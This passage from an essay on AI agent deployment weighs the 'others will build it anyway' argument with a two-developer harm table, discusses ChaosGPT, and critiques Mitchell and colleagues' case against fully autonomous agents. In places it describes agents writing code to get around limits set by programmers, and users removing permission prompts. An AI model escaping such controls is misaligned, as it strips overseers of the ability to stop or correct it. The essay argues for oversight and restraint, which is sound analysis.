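The argument is weakest when the others are using it too. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

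A similar mistake could lead two AI developers to release agents that neither wants to release. Suppose each has a million potential users, and a first-party agent again causes 1 unit of harm per user and a third-party agent causes 4. If only one developer releases an agent, 700,000 of the other's potential users choose it, 100,000 use a third-party agent and 200,000 work by hand. If neither releases one, 100,000 people in each group still use a third-party agent and the rest work by hand. The table shows the total harm across both groups.

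| | Second developer releases | Second developer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| First developer releases | 2.0 million | 2.1 million |
| First developer holds back | 2.1 million | 0.8 million |

If each developer expects the other to release, each can truthfully say that its own release will reduce harm by 100,000 units. But together they cause 1.2 million more units of harm than if both had held back, and each one's expectation seems justified because the other acted on the same expectation.

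Wrongly releasing also adds far more harm than wrongly holding back (1.3 million units compared with 100,000). With these numbers, a developer that cared only about reducing harm should release only if it were at least 93% sure that the other would, which requires much stronger evidence than a vague sense that agents are coming anyway.

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post about agents didn't want all the major labs to build something like ChaosGPT, the agent told to destroy humanity, just because each expected the others to. The commenter thought this worry didn't apply to ChaosGPT itself, because somebody was going to build it whatever they expected OpenAI or Anthropic to do. Most cases would be like ChaosGPT, the commenter thought, because the large companies had too little of an advantage over everyone else. Even then, the commenter thought it was good to test such an agent carefully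 in a controlled environment before others built it, but probably a bad idea to build a better version or to build it much sooner.

Whether agents are like ChaosGPT depends on the feature. Outsiders will remove permission prompts and run agents overnight whatever developers do. But only a few companies can train a leading model to use a computer well, and they watch each other closely. If one of them trains such a model because it expects the others to, the argument that others will do it anyway may well be self-fulfilling. The same is true if outsiders can build the agent only because the developer sold them the trained model.

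In the two-developer example, each would hold back if it were sure the other would too. A believable public promise to hold back if the other company does might therefore be enough. Such a promise would be less likely to work if releasing the feature were very profitable, since each company would be tempted to break it. Venkatesh discusses a comparable problem in the clothing industry, where a factory that treats its workers better may lose business to one that doesn't. He suggests that such problems may need a political and collective solution.

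### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face (2025) argue for restraint by everyone. They describe five levels of AI system, according to how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call a fully autonomous agent, it can write and run new code beyond the limits that people have set. This is the only level they say nobody should build.

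Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows as people give up control. At the first four levels of autonomy, programmers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent an agent from doing things such as contacting strangers. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around this. Errors can also accumulate, and steps that seem safe can combine to cause harm. The paper recalls a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people prevented a disaster by checking other warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues therefore prefer semi-autonomous agents, with reliable ways for people to override them and tests to check that the agents stay within their limits.

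They reached this conclusion by reviewing research, products and marketing, and did not measure how often agents cause harm. Later evidence complicates their view of human control, because an automated classifier in Anthropic's coding study stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. Their statement that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also harder to defend now that so many programmers choose to let agents write and run code unattended. But neither point shows that an unattended agent is safe without a sandbox or a way to stop it.

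Mitchell and colleagues reply to people who think full autonomy would be useful, for instance in understanding human intelligence or correcting human errors, but they don't address the claim that others will build it anyway. One answer is that their rule applies to those others too, and if every developer followed it, none could use the rest as an excuse. This is a reasonable answer to OpenAI or Anthropic, which might reach an agreement or have to obey the same law. But the rule does less to stop a hobbyist, who can download an open-weight model, including from Hugging Face, and let it run whatever code it writes.

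Their preference for semi-autonomous agents suggests a better answer, which is that a developer can offer a less autonomous agent instead of matching whatever outsiders build. Suppose an outsider's fully autonomous agent causes 4 units of harm per user, a developer's version would cause 2, and the developer's semi-autonomous agent would cause 1. The developer's fully autonomous agent might draw more people away from the outsider's, giving it a displacement share of 40%, compared with 30% for the semi-autonomous one. With a million users each, the fully autonomous agent would still add 400,000 units of harm overall, while the semi-autonomous one would remove 200,000. The semi-autonomous agent would be the better choice unless its displacement share fell below 15%, which could happen if most people who use outsiders' agents do so because they don't want an agent that stops to ask them questions.
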